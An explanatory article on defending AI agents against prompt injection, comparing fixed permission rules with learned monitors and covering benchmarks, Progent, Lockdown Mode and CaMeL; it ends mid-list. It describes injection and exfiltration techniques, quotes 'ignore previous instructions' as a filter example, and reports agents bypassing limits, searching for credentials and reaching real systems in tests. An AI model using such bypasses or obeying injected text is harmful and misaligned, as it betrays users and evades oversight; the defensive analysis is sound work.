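# Content-blind deterministic guardrails and learned monitors for AI agents

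## AI agents, prompt injection and the two kinds of guardrail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which let it search a mailbox, load a web page, run a command or send money. Because agents act on text that strangers wrote, developers add guardrails that decide which actions may take effect. Some guardrails are fixed rules about tools, permissions and the origin of data that ignore what the text means. Others are trained models that read the text or the agent's proposed action and estimate whether it is dangerous. The two kinds fail in different ways, and much of the argument about securing agents is about how much to rely on each.

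### The agent loop

A language model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that gives it a list of tools and executes the requests it writes. Each request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and amount for a payment tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the process into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, the surrounding program executes the call, and the result is added to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. The process then repeats from the second step.

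Most researchers treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted, because outsiders can write the web pages, emails and shared files that tools return. All of this text sits in one context, which the model processes as a single sequence. Developers put separators between the parts, but text in one part can imitate text in another. An attacker exploits this with a prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them.

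Attackers already try prompt injection outside the laboratory. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

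### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and compared the attack to SQL injection, which targets programs that query SQL databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a string. To look up a user, it writes `select * from users where username = '`, adds whatever the visitor typed, and closes the quotation mark. A visitor who types `'; drop table users;` ends the quotation early and adds a command that makes the database delete the table.

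Parameterized queries worked against SQL injection without needing filters to recognize malicious input. The programmer writes the query with a question mark where the username belongs, which fixes its structure, and the program supplies the typed text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern, which they summarize as "detection lost and structure won", in the history of other attacks that pass data off as code.

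Language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and data differently, while a model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. In 2022 Willison hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. One GPT-3 model already had these, but injections in the data input still worked. By April 2023 he thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

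David C calls the SQL comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to see the model as a confused deputy, a component that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges, and he advises developers to limit what the system can do with deterministic safeguards outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues like the comparison but give much the same advice. They recommend enforcing the separation between instructions and data around the model if nobody can enforce it inside.

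Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a 99% mitigation is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. He points out that parameterized queries protect completely against SQL injection. His objection is stronger because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance than that.

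### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Attackers are only one of the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the guardrails on the company's coding agent, lists four.

- **Excess initiative.** The agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, meaning versions of the code, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.
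- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- **Prompt injection.** Text planted in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent to the attacker's task.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. At the time of writing Anthropic did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

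The first two can happen without an attacker or hostile text, so a defence that looks only for injected instructions cannot catch them. A check on the action itself applies whatever the cause, and Anthropic bases its defence on this. But such a check has to determine what the user authorized, because the same command would have been ordinary work if the user had named those remote branches and asked for their deletion.

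### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail can act at four places in the loop. The earliest is on what the agent reads. Anthropic's coding agent has a detector there, which scans files, web pages and command output and adds a warning to the context when something looks like an attempt at hijacking. A guardrail on the plan fixes the steps of the task before the model opens any untrusted content, so that a web page cannot add a step. On the tool call, the surrounding program holds each request and checks it before executing it. The last place is the environment: a sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach, even when every other check has let a call through. (Developers also train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in the data. That alters the agent and puts nothing between a fooled agent and its tools.)

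A guardrail's placement changes what it has to decide. An attacker can word an instruction in endlessly many ways, but the resulting payment has one recipient and one amount. However, a check at the tool call happens after the model has read the hostile text, and it doesn't stop the agent from showing its user a misleading summary.

### Fixed rules, trained models and what lies between

A content-blind guardrail is a deterministic rule that allows or blocks an agent's actions based on tool names, permissions, data types, destinations or the origin of data. Examples are "this agent may read email but not send it" and "no payments to accounts outside the address book". The second rule checks an argument of the tool call, but it only compares an account number with a list, without judging meaning. A learned monitor is a trained model that reads text or proposed actions and estimates whether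 they are harmful or unauthorized. It can sometimes distinguish a request to delete one's own test file from a request to delete a colleague's work, which a short list of permissions cannot do.

The two kinds of guardrail are the ends of a range, because the distinction combines two separate properties: whether fixed code or a trained model makes the decision, and how much of the content that decision uses. A regular expression, a pattern for matching text, can block every email that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". It always gives the same answer for the same email, but it depends entirely on wording, and David C warns against such blocklists because an attacker can always rephrase.

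Anthropic's monitor for tool calls departs from the pure type in the other direction. It is a language model, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and tool results, because hostile text arrives in them. As a result, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

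Narisetty and colleagues describe a system in which a language model writes the policy and deterministic code enforces it. An attacker who cannot get past the code can still try to influence the model that writes the policy.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers have an old standard for a component that allows or denies actions. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set it out for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The worrying case was a user with legitimate access who ran hostile programs from the inside. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

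1. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check can switch it off.
2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the same standard.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

The panel measured GCOS III, an operating system of the day, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system's supervisor program ran without this check when working on the user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

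A few hundred lines of code that compare tool calls with a policy can plausibly meet all three requirements. A learned monitor can meet the second if the surrounding program sends every call through it. Tampering is harder to prevent, because whoever writes the text a model reads has some influence over its verdict. In 2022 Willison reproduced an example in which the injected text included an instruction for the injection detector to report that nothing had happened, and the detector, itself a prompted language model, did so. A learned monitor cannot yet meet the third requirement, because nobody can analyse a large neural network completely enough to know its output for every input.

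With either kind of guardrail, it takes care to ensure that the check runs every time. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent had approved all shell commands in advance for convenience. If those approvals had stayed in force, the most damaging commands would never have reached the learned monitor. Anthropic therefore suspends such approvals when the monitor takes over, but it concedes that its list of approvals to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

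A monitor can meet the standard and still enforce a bad policy, such as a rule that lets the agent pay anyone. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* stresses that the concept does not address whether a policy is appropriate.

### Measuring errors, and the AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers measure a guardrail on its own by its false positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its miss rate (or false negative rate), the share of dangerous actions it lets through. A guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. When dangerous actions are rare, most blocked actions can be harmless even if the false positive rate is low. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a guardrail with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about ten harmless actions for every dangerous one the agent attempts.

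Two further measures describe the agent and its defences together. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The attack success rate can be low even without a guardrail, so measuring a guardrail's contribution requires a comparison with the undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 0% for a small open model running office tasks with no defence. In the run they traced, the model read the injected instruction and went on answering the user's question.

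Most figures of this kind come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, travel booking and online banking). Each setting also has attacker goals, such as sending a colleague a phishing link. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulation to check whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker achieved the goal. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

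AgentDojo's designers intended researchers to add new attacks for each new defence. Narisetty and colleagues object that, in practice, researchers mostly test their defences on the fixed set of injections supplied with AgentDojo, which were written before those defences existed. The wording of an injection greatly affects whether it succeeds. Against GPT-4o, an injection that addressed the model by the wrong name succeeded in 23.7% of cases, compared with 45.8% for the neutral version. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore evidence that a defence resists those particular injections, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who knows the defence.

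### An invoice to pay

One of the banking tasks asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. A small change makes this a harder test that is useful for comparing mechanisms. Suppose a user tells an assistant with email and payment tools, "Please pay the invoice that arrived today," without giving an amount or account number. The agent has to search the inbox, open a message, copy both values from it and call the payment tool. The user authorized a payment, but the amount and account number come from an email that a stranger could have written.

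The stranger can attack in two ways. The email can carry a hidden instruction, for example to forward the rest of the inbox or to send as much money as possible to another account. Or it can contain no instruction, only a believable invoice with the wrong account number. This second attack is older than AI agents. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* describes criminals who pose as suppliers to redirect payments or change bank details. Fraudsters now combine the two attacks. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers, with hidden instructions for any agent that read the mail.

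Removing the payment tool would prevent a fraudulent payment, but also the legitimate one, and a hidden instruction could still make the agent forward the inbox. Keeping the tool gives the attacker everything needed for the fraudulent payment. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. A rule that no outside data may influence a payment would stop the agent from paying the legitimate invoice. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, because the user has authorized the agent to act on what it finds along the way. They argue that existing benchmarks largely omit these tasks, which makes defences that shut out the context look better than they are.

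Such tasks are usually handled by endorsement, in which a trusted person looks at the account number and decides to treat it as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues regard these tasks as the deepest open problem for defences that control actions, because an attacker can deceive the person asked to confirm, and confirmation requests wear down that person's attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts.

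## Limiting tools, commands and network access

People approve most of what an agent asks for, so it helps to decide in advance what the agent can do. The simplest content-blind guardrails do this with lists and switches for tools, commands, files and network addresses. Most of the evidence about them comes from coding agents, which can do a lot of damage because they work on a command line. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 coding agents and found each of the rules described here in at least some of them.

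### What each rule checks

A tool allowlist is a list of the tools an agent may call. If `send_email` is not on the list, the program running the agent refuses the call, however persuasive the text that led to it. A basic allowlist checks only the tool's name, not the arguments, so an agent that is allowed to send email can send it to anyone.

Limiting tools does little to restrict an agent that has a command line, because that single tool can do almost anything. Developers therefore limit commands too. A command allowlist lets the listed commands run, and either refuses all others or asks the user about them. A command denylist blocks commands the developer considers dangerous, such as the recursive deletion `rm -rf`, and lets everything else run. Both compare the text of a command with a pattern, and neither checks what the program does once it starts. For example, an agent that is allowed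 to run `python` can run any Python script, including one that deletes files, even if `rm` is on the denylist.

A read-only mode blocks lasting changes, including those the user wants, but the agent can still read a password. Path limits confine reading, writing or both to chosen folders. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, the usual setting restricts writing to the project folder and leaves most of the disk readable. A path limit doesn't check what the agent writes inside a permitted folder. It also has to account for symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file in another. Zhu and colleagues note that products handle these links differently.

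Default-deny network access blocks every connection except those to listed addresses. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built a careful version, described in *Permission Denied*. All of the agent's traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediary program that blocks connections to any domain outside a list of 205. The proxy runs with higher privileges than the agent, so the agent cannot reconfigure it. It also checks the numerical address behind each permitted name, in case that address is forbidden. It does not inspect what the agent sends to a permitted domain.

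A command list checks the request the agent writes. In *Permission Denied*, the operating system enforces the limits instead, and every program the agent starts inherits them, so the agent cannot escape them by launching a script. This comes closer to Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

A product can also include a rule that gives no protection until the user turns it on. Zhu and colleagues confirmed a read-only mode in 31 coding agents, and 30 of them leave it off by default.

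### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one capability prevents this theft however the attacker words the instruction, and the system doesn't have to recognize the attack.

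People can easily assemble the combination by accident. An email tool gives the agent private data and lets any stranger put text in front of the model by sending a message. Data can leave inside the address of any web request a tool makes, any image a chat window loads, or any link the user clicks. Willison's example is a single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three capabilities. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

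Willison advises users to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out all at once. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, adds that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because the agent stays useful without it.

The trifecta is about theft, but an injected instruction can also delete files or spend money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases with a wider set of properties. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of them in one session:

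- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to forward the user's inbox. The developer can remove untrusted input (A) by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. The developer can remove private data (B) by running the assistant without any real user data, which is practical mainly in a test environment. To restrict external communication (C), the developer can let the assistant send new email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

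The restriction on C still lets the assistant communicate, but with fewer people, so its safety depends on who is on the list of people it can contact. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through. For example, it can start on the open web without private data, then permanently give up external communication before it opens internal systems.

The fallback on human approval is the weakest part. Willison describes a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Meta concedes a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Meta also says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers.

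### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced an optional setting that blocks many of the ways data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI first offered it to organizations, on February 13, and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. Lockdown Mode disables agent mode and deep research, ChatGPT's feature for long web investigations. ChatGPT also cannot download files for analysis or show images from the web, and code written in its Canvas editor cannot use the network. Users can still upload files and generate images.

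Web browsing still works, but only on cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds. A hostile page might instruct the model to open an address on the attacker's server with the user's home town added at the end. In ordinary browsing, requesting that address sends the town to the attacker, even if the page doesn't exist. With cached browsing, OpenAI looks for a stored copy, and no live request leaves its network. Blocking web images prevents the same kind of leak, because loading an image also sends a request to the server that holds it.

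OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong when the setting is on. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the setting will keep data from leaving, and it names connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

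Apps are the largest gap for organizations, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn them all off in administrator-managed workspaces. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. Writing to a trusted app is risky if an outsider might see what the agent wrote. Reading from the app is less likely to leak data directly, but it can give the agent sensitive data that is then leaked another way.

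Willison likes the design because no AI model decides what data may leave, so an attacker has no model to manipulate. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful when the mode is on. OpenAI recommends the setting only for people with sensitive data who want stricter protection.

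### Rules on tool arguments

Blocking a tool entirely often prevents legitimate uses, but allowing every use lets attacks through. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses rules that cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. Each rule specifies whether it allows or forbids a call, which tool it applies to, what conditions the arguments must meet, and what happens if it blocks the call. For example, `allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"` allows the agent to send Slack messages to Alice. Conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match text against a pattern.

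When the agent requests a tool call, Progent collects the rules for that tool. It checks the call's arguments against each rule's conditions, trying rules that forbid the call before rules that allow it, and follows the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and can try another way to finish the task.

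The right rules depend on the task, and often on what the agent finds along the way. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can limit posting to that recipient. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows `send_email`, so the call fails, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

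A language model proposes the initial policy and the updates, so hostile text could influence what it proposes. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the old one already allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the new policy needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, makes the comparison for all possible tool-call arguments.

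On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy update that expanded the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When they kept the initial policy fixed, the rate was 2.5%. Automatic updates did better, even with careless approval, because most updates narrowed the agent's permissions and only 6% expanded them.

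No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. But the experiment assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address, and real users are often less careful. Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Rules of this kind cannot prevent those attacks, because the task requires the agent to book a hotel.

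The Progent paper also tested a simpler defence in which a language model picks the tools for a task and removes the rest, without limiting their arguments. This defence let more attacks through than Progent and reduced utility more. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the legitimate ones.

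Progent's designers produced all these figures, although Narisetty and colleagues have since run their own small adaptive test. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes the heavy reliance on correct and complete policies, since people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it cannot prevent an injection from changing the text of an answer.

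### Switching rules on and off in six coding agents

Zhu and colleagues measured how well rules like these work in products that programmers already use. They wrote 23 coding tasks and planted hostile material around them, in places such as documentation, configuration files and tool descriptions. Much of it resembles ordinary project text. In one task, the user asks only for a scheduler that retries failed jobs after increasing delays. The maintenance notes list emptying the job queue as a necessary part of the repair, and the release notes include a request that the agent upload a credential.

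The researchers ran the tasks in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all with the same language model, GLM-5.2. They tested each security setting both on and off where the product allowed it. They ran each combination of task, agent and setting ten times, for 2,500 trials in total. Ordinary code then checked files, databases and the servers that would have received stolen data.

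The percentages below differ slightly from the usual measures because they are shares of checks rather than of whole trials. Each trial includes several checks for legitimate work and several for attack effects.

| Setting | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on | Agents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% | 6 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% | 6 |
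| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% | 6 |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% | 4 |
| Path limits | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% | 4 |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% | 6 |
| Marking a project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100.0% → 80.0% | 5 |
| Prompt-injection filter | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% | 1 |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% | 6 |

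Each setting had its own tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the settings. It shows how much each one hindered the work its designers chose to test it on.

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but reduced utility by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 checks that no longer passed, 161 required a network connection, while results for checks on local code hardly changed. In one task, the agent had to repair a project's list of dependencies and install them from an online registry, but the installation also triggered a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. Blocking network access prevented both the data theft and the installation.

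Read-only mode lowered utility even more, by 34.0 points. The security gain was small because attack effects were already rare, falling from 10 of 120 checks to 1. Most of the lost utility came from checks that required the agent to save a change, so someone who only wants code explained would lose much less and could reasonably leave the mode on.

With the denylists in place, attacks almost disappeared and utility rose. About half of the extra utility came from two agents that no longer invalidated their reports by including a secret signing key. The denylists evidently covered the commands these attacks relied on, so the result is little evidence of how well a denylist would stop an attack that uses an unlisted command.

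Results differed widely between products, which the averages don't show. With a command allowlist, attack success fell to 18.3% in Qwen Code but only to 95.0% in gptme. Path limits eliminated the attacks in Codex CLI and gptme but made no difference in Claude Code, where attack success stayed at 97.5%. A buyer can therefore infer very little about a product's protection from the fact that it has path limits. Marking projects as untrusted reduced utility in only one of the five agents, Gemini CLI, which refused to start.

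Automatically approving an agent's permission requests removes a guardrail. Attacks succeeded more than three times as often with automatic approval as when a separate language model reviewed the requests in place of a person. For Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, utility changed by less than three points, so automatic approval made these three agents much riskier for almost no extra work done.

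Only gptme could be tested with its prompt-injection filter on and off. The filter searches tool results for explicit injection phrases. With it on, successful attack checks fell from 16 to 14 out of 60. The filter misses instructions disguised as normal release steps because they contain no such phrases.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that results could change with another language model, and that simulated services differ from real ones. Davidovich and colleagues tested more broadly how restrictions affect agents' success rates and costs, though not security. They ran 12 combinations of model and coding agent on 89 command-line tasks, with and without a strict policy. The policy combined the proxy with its 205 domains, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. It lowered every combination's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost of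 a task by 16.0% to 167.3%.

Some of that loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy forbade. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Nearly all of this fall came from tasks whose standard solution failed under the policy. An organization could therefore estimate the drop in success by running known solutions to its own tasks under the proposed rules.

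### How the rules fail

These rules most often fail because the agent can achieve a blocked effect through something the rules permit. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in Qwen Code, where the allowlist blocked a malicious checking script. The agent finished the legitimate work and then ran the same script through Python, which was on the list. In another trial it completed the task without the script, so running it had helped only the attacker. Willison reports a similar case in Google's coding tool Antigravity, where the file tools blocked access to a credentials file and the agent read it from the command line instead.

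Agents also look for workarounds when no attacker is involved. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents under their strict policy rarely gave up. When the policy blocked a download, an agent might rebuild the missing software from source code or find substitute data. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, such workarounds accounted for almost all of the added cost. These workarounds stayed within the policy, but agents this persistent will find a gap in a weaker one.

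Data can also leak through permitted destinations. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could connect only to listed domains, but one of them was Anthropic's service for developers. According to Willison, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload files there, into an account the attacker controlled. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user without approval, but images in the message could send data to outside servers when the user opened it.

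Even a precise rule about which web addresses an agent can open may leave a way to leak data. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened, so it could not add private data to an address. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, so that a series of permitted visits spelled out the user's name. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the assistant from following links on pages it had fetched.

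Users and administrators also loosen rules. Someone who needs a live web page can turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat, and that chat may contain a hostile document. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent allows more than the task needs if a user wrongly approves broader permissions or describes the task vaguely.

Sometimes a rule is not in force. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Several models then gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later review that found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising outside systems. To check that rules are in force, Davidovich and colleagues attempt forbidden actions,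 including likely bypasses, before each run and discard the environment if one succeeds.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It then cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is the bluntest network limit, and it rules out any evaluation that needs the live web.

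### Paying the invoice under these rules

An assistant that has to pay an invoice needs to read email and make a payment. It doesn't need a command line or a tool for sending email, so the developer can leave both out. Without the sending tool, the assistant can't follow a hidden instruction to forward the inbox by email. Read-only mode would block the payment itself. A network rule can limit the assistant to the mail server and the bank, but it can't stop a fraudulent transfer that goes through the same bank as a legitimate one.

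Under Meta's rule, the task needs supervision because the assistant reads text from strangers, has access to a private inbox and a bank account, and moves money. A person therefore has to approve the payment, but a believable invoice may deceive that person too.

A rule on arguments can do better. For example, the developer might allow payments only to suppliers already in the address book and only up to €5,000. This blocks payment of the believable invoice with a stranger's account number, whether or not the invoice contains a hidden instruction. It also blocks the first payment to a new supplier and any payment to an existing supplier that has changed banks. A policy derived only from the user's request is harder to restrict this way, because "pay the invoice that arrived today" contains no account number. The policy must either allow any recipient, which lets the fraud through, or require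 someone to approve the account after the assistant has read the email.

A payment can go to a known supplier for a modest amount and still not be one the user wants to make. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both satisfy the payment rules, but nobody has authorized the agent to enter into a new contract.

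## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Rules about tools and arguments limit what an agent can do after it has read hostile text. Another approach keeps untrusted content away from the planner, the model that chooses the actions and makes the tool calls. A separate, quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed this split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (LLM stands for large language model). The planner takes the user's instructions and has access to tools. The quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other outside text, and the developer should expect an attacker to take it over at any moment. A controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools, calls both models and stores results in variables. The planner receives the variables' names but never their contents.

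Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2". The controller replaces the name with the summary and shows the result to the user.

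If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the order can affect only the summary, because the quarantined model can't delete anything and the planner never reads it. The controller handles every email this way, so it doesn't have to recognize the attack. This makes the design content-blind even though it contains two language models.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a manipulated summary to trick the user into copying a block of encoded text that contains private data and pasting it into a website. The split also doesn't help if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request, because the planner treats all user input as trusted.

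### Fixing the steps in advance

The dual-LLM pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In all six, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The patterns are not meant for general-purpose agents, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider unlikely to become reliably safe with current language models.

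| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
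| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text only as named variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which then runs on the data | The values in the program |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model words its reply | The action chosen before the deletion |

Suppose an assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Under plan-then-execute, it commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A stranger's calendar invitation can't add another email or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

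How much an attacker can do with the arguments depends on the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file-tidying agent that commits to using only `find` and `mv`, the commands for searching and moving. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### CaMeL

The dual-LLM pattern has a similar weakness, which Google DeepMind researchers pointed out when they introduced their CaMeL system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model extract the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address,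 and the planner can't detect this because it receives only a variable name. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL keeps the two models but adds a record of where each value came from. It works as follows:

1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. The program contains every tool call the task needs.
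2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one operation at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so an address extracted from an email still counts as coming from that email.
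5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags of the arguments against a policy for that tool. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the system can block it or ask the user.

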